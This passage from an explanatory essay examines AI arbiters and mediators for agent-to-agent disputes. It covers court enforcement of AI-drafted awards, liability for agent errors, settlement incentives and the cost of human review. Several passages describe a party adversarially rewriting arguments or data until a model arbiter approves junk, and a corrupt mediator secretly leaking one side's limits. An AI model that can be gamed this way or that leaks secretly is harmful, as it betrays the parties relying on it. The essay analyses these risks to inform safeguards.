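"Correct" here means what the legal materials required. A judge who departs from them may be making a mistake or avoiding a result that seems unjust. Each experiment also used a single case with fixed materials. Wang and colleagues found that written comments could reverse many correct decisions without adding any facts, so a model that is unaffected by sympathy for a defendant may still be swayed by a party that can rewrite its argument a hundred times.

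If commercial arbiters behave like these models, they will be able to apply terms that no script could express, but they might not depart from a clear term when its result is harsh. If A's server refused B's upload until after the deadline, such an arbiter might refund A, just as a script would. If the contract also stated that nobody may benefit from a delay they caused, the same arbiter would probably pay B. Parties who want leniency would be wise to write it into the contract, which would also make the arbiter's decision easier to predict.

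### Whether courts enforce an award made by AI

When the money is in escrow, an arbiter can pay the winner without a court. The winner needs a court if the award exceeds the escrow, and the loser may go to court to get the award annulled.

On April 22, 2026, a Canadian court annulled an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning, the first publicly reported annulment of this kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A medical clinic in Quebec had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a health authority, and a human arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late. Every legal source in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted the result without checking it.

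The Quebec Superior Court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. It accepted that an arbitrator may use AI as they would a law clerk, but held that AI must not drive the decision and that arbitrators must not delegate the drafting of an award. The AAA's procedure would be hard to reconcile with the rule on drafting, since its AI writes the first draft. Mayer Brown still considers the AAA's safeguards a useful model, because the parties consent and a human reviews the result.

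An award that no human signs is less legally secure. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. In the United States, the law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether courts would enforce a "pure AI" award under the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act. But the act is meant to hold parties to what they agreed, and they may have agreed to an award made only by AI. Another law professor, David Horton, pointed out that courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. He doubted that one invented citation would be enough.

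*LaPaglia v. Valve* could have tested this. A consumer who had lost an arbitration against the game company Valve asked a federal court in California to annul the award, partly on the ground that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. The evidence was weak. As the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted in 2025, it included ChatGPT output saying that AI had probably written the award. In December 2025 the court dismissed the case without deciding the question, because the dispute raised no issue of federal law and involved less than $75,000. A and B's $10,000 dispute would also be too small, so they would probably have to go to a state court.

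State law may soon be stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a California bill, SB 574, would generally prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The analysis lists the AAA as an opponent of the bill. Under the AAA's rules, the AI drafts a "preliminary decision", which is close to what the bill forbids. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) described the bill as near enactment with this prohibition intact. Horton warned that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

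### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

American law already allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The contract binds the principals, so an award against an agent is in practice an award against its principal.

The principal also bears much of the risk that the agent goes beyond its instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the agent's transfers, even ones outside the intended scope. The test for credit cards is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers such payments too. Some retailers take the same position in their terms, including Target, which PYMNTS reports treats an agent's choices as the customer's.

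Contract law gives some relief for mistakes, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses. A court may release a party from a contract it made by mistake if, for example, the other side had reason to know of the mistake. If A's agent offered $100,000 for a dataset that B had advertised at $10,000, A would have a fair case. A's case would be much weaker if the agent had only misjudged how useful the data would be. A program that executes the terms can't tell these cases apart, but an arbiter that exercises judgment can if the parties have given it the power to.

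The AAA makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for correcting the AI's errors, but under its rules neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for damages. A party has ten business days to ask for clerical or arithmetical errors to be corrected, and after that its only recourse is a court.

### An arbiter that can only propose

A settlement mediator, which proposes a compromise but can't impose it, raises fewer of these legal problems because the parties agree to the result. The AAA's rules let parties pause a case for 30 days to try mediation. They can also choose a non-binding award at the start, which neither side may use as evidence in another proceeding.

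A mediator can help even without any power, because people often fail to settle when both are too confident. Suppose A and B are fighting over the $10,000 in escrow and a binding ruling would cost each of them $1,250. A believes it will win with probability a, and B believes it will win with probability b. A settlement can make both better off, by their own estimates, only if

(a + b − 1) × 10,000 < 2,500.

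If both sides think they have a 70% chance of winning, the left side is $4,000 and they will not settle. Each expects $7,000 − $1,250 = $5,750 from a ruling, and the escrow can't pay both that much. If a mediator they trust reads the file and persuades each to lower its estimate to 60%, the left side falls to $2,000. Each now expects $4,750 from a ruling, so both do better by settling for $5,000 each.

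A corrupt or deceived mediator can also do less damage than a judge. If it proposes giving B everything, A can refuse. If it secretly tells B the least that A would accept, B gains at most the $500 left over in this example, while a bribed judge could give B the whole $10,000. The main danger is that A's agent, which is also a language model, accepts a bad proposal because it sounds authoritative.

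Some evidence suggests that language models can do the mediator's work. Jinzhe Tan, Hannes Westermann and colleagues tested this on 50 written disputes in their 2024 paper *Robots in the Middle*. People who didn't know which answers came from a model rated its choice of intervention as good as or better than a human's in 62% of cases, and its messages in 84%. But they judged how the interventions read, and no real parties had to decide whether to settle.

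A mediator can't make up for a bad fallback, either. If the escrow pays B whenever the parties fail to agree, B has no reason to accept less than $10,000, even for junk. If the fallback is an equal split, B can get $5,000 for junk by refusing every proposal. If the fallback is a good judge, A might expect to win against junk 95% of the time, but it would still spend $1,250 on the ruling. That leaves it an expected $8,250, so it might let B keep up to $1,750 to settle. If the loser paid both sides' costs, A would expect $9,375 and concede at most $625.

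A mediator backed by a sound arbiter keeps much of the benefit of an intelligent arbiter, with less risk. It could settle most disputes cheaply, so that only the rest would need an expensive ruling.

### What a human reviewer adds

Some planned systems for agents would also use human arbitrators. In an interview published on October 17, 2026, Jeremy Allaire, who heads the stablecoin company Circle, described a project for Circle's blockchain, Arc. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports that AI jurors or arbitrators would assess disputed work alongside human arbitrators before any payment. Allaire didn't present the project as a working service.

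Human review makes rulings more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct rulings that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct rulings:

| AI's error rate | Error rate after review |
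|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.4% |

This reviewer improves results if the judge's error rate is above about 3.2% and worsens them if it is lower. The reviewer's figures are invented, and a tired or trusting reviewer could do worse. The Quebec arbitrator did not even check whether his sources existed. The AAA's procedure reduces this risk by involving the arbitrator in the key issues before there is a draft, so their first view of the case is not a finished ruling.

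If B has practised until the AI always approves its junk, the AI's average error rate no longer matters. A person probably has different weaknesses from the AI, so the same junk may not fool them. Suppose the AI approves 90% of good data and the same reviewer checks every verdict. Review then keeps B honest only if it catches about 65% of the junk the AI approves, slightly more than in the table.

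Human review is worth the money for a claim like the one in Quebec, but for small deals it can cost more than the amount in dispute. Suppose agents make a million sales to each other at $5 each, and 1% lead to a dispute. If a person earning $200 an hour spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 disputes, the reviews would take 1,667 hours and cost about $333,000, to settle claims worth $50,000 in total. The agents might also have to wait days for an answer that a model could give in seconds.

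The operator could instead let the AI's verdicts take effect at once and have people review a random 200 of them, for about $6,700. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and the reviewers judged correctly, the error rate estimated from this sample would usually be within three percentage points of the true rate. The operator could then replace a bad model or correct its prompt. But each false verdict would have only a 2% chance of being reviewed, so the reviews would do little to deter bribery.
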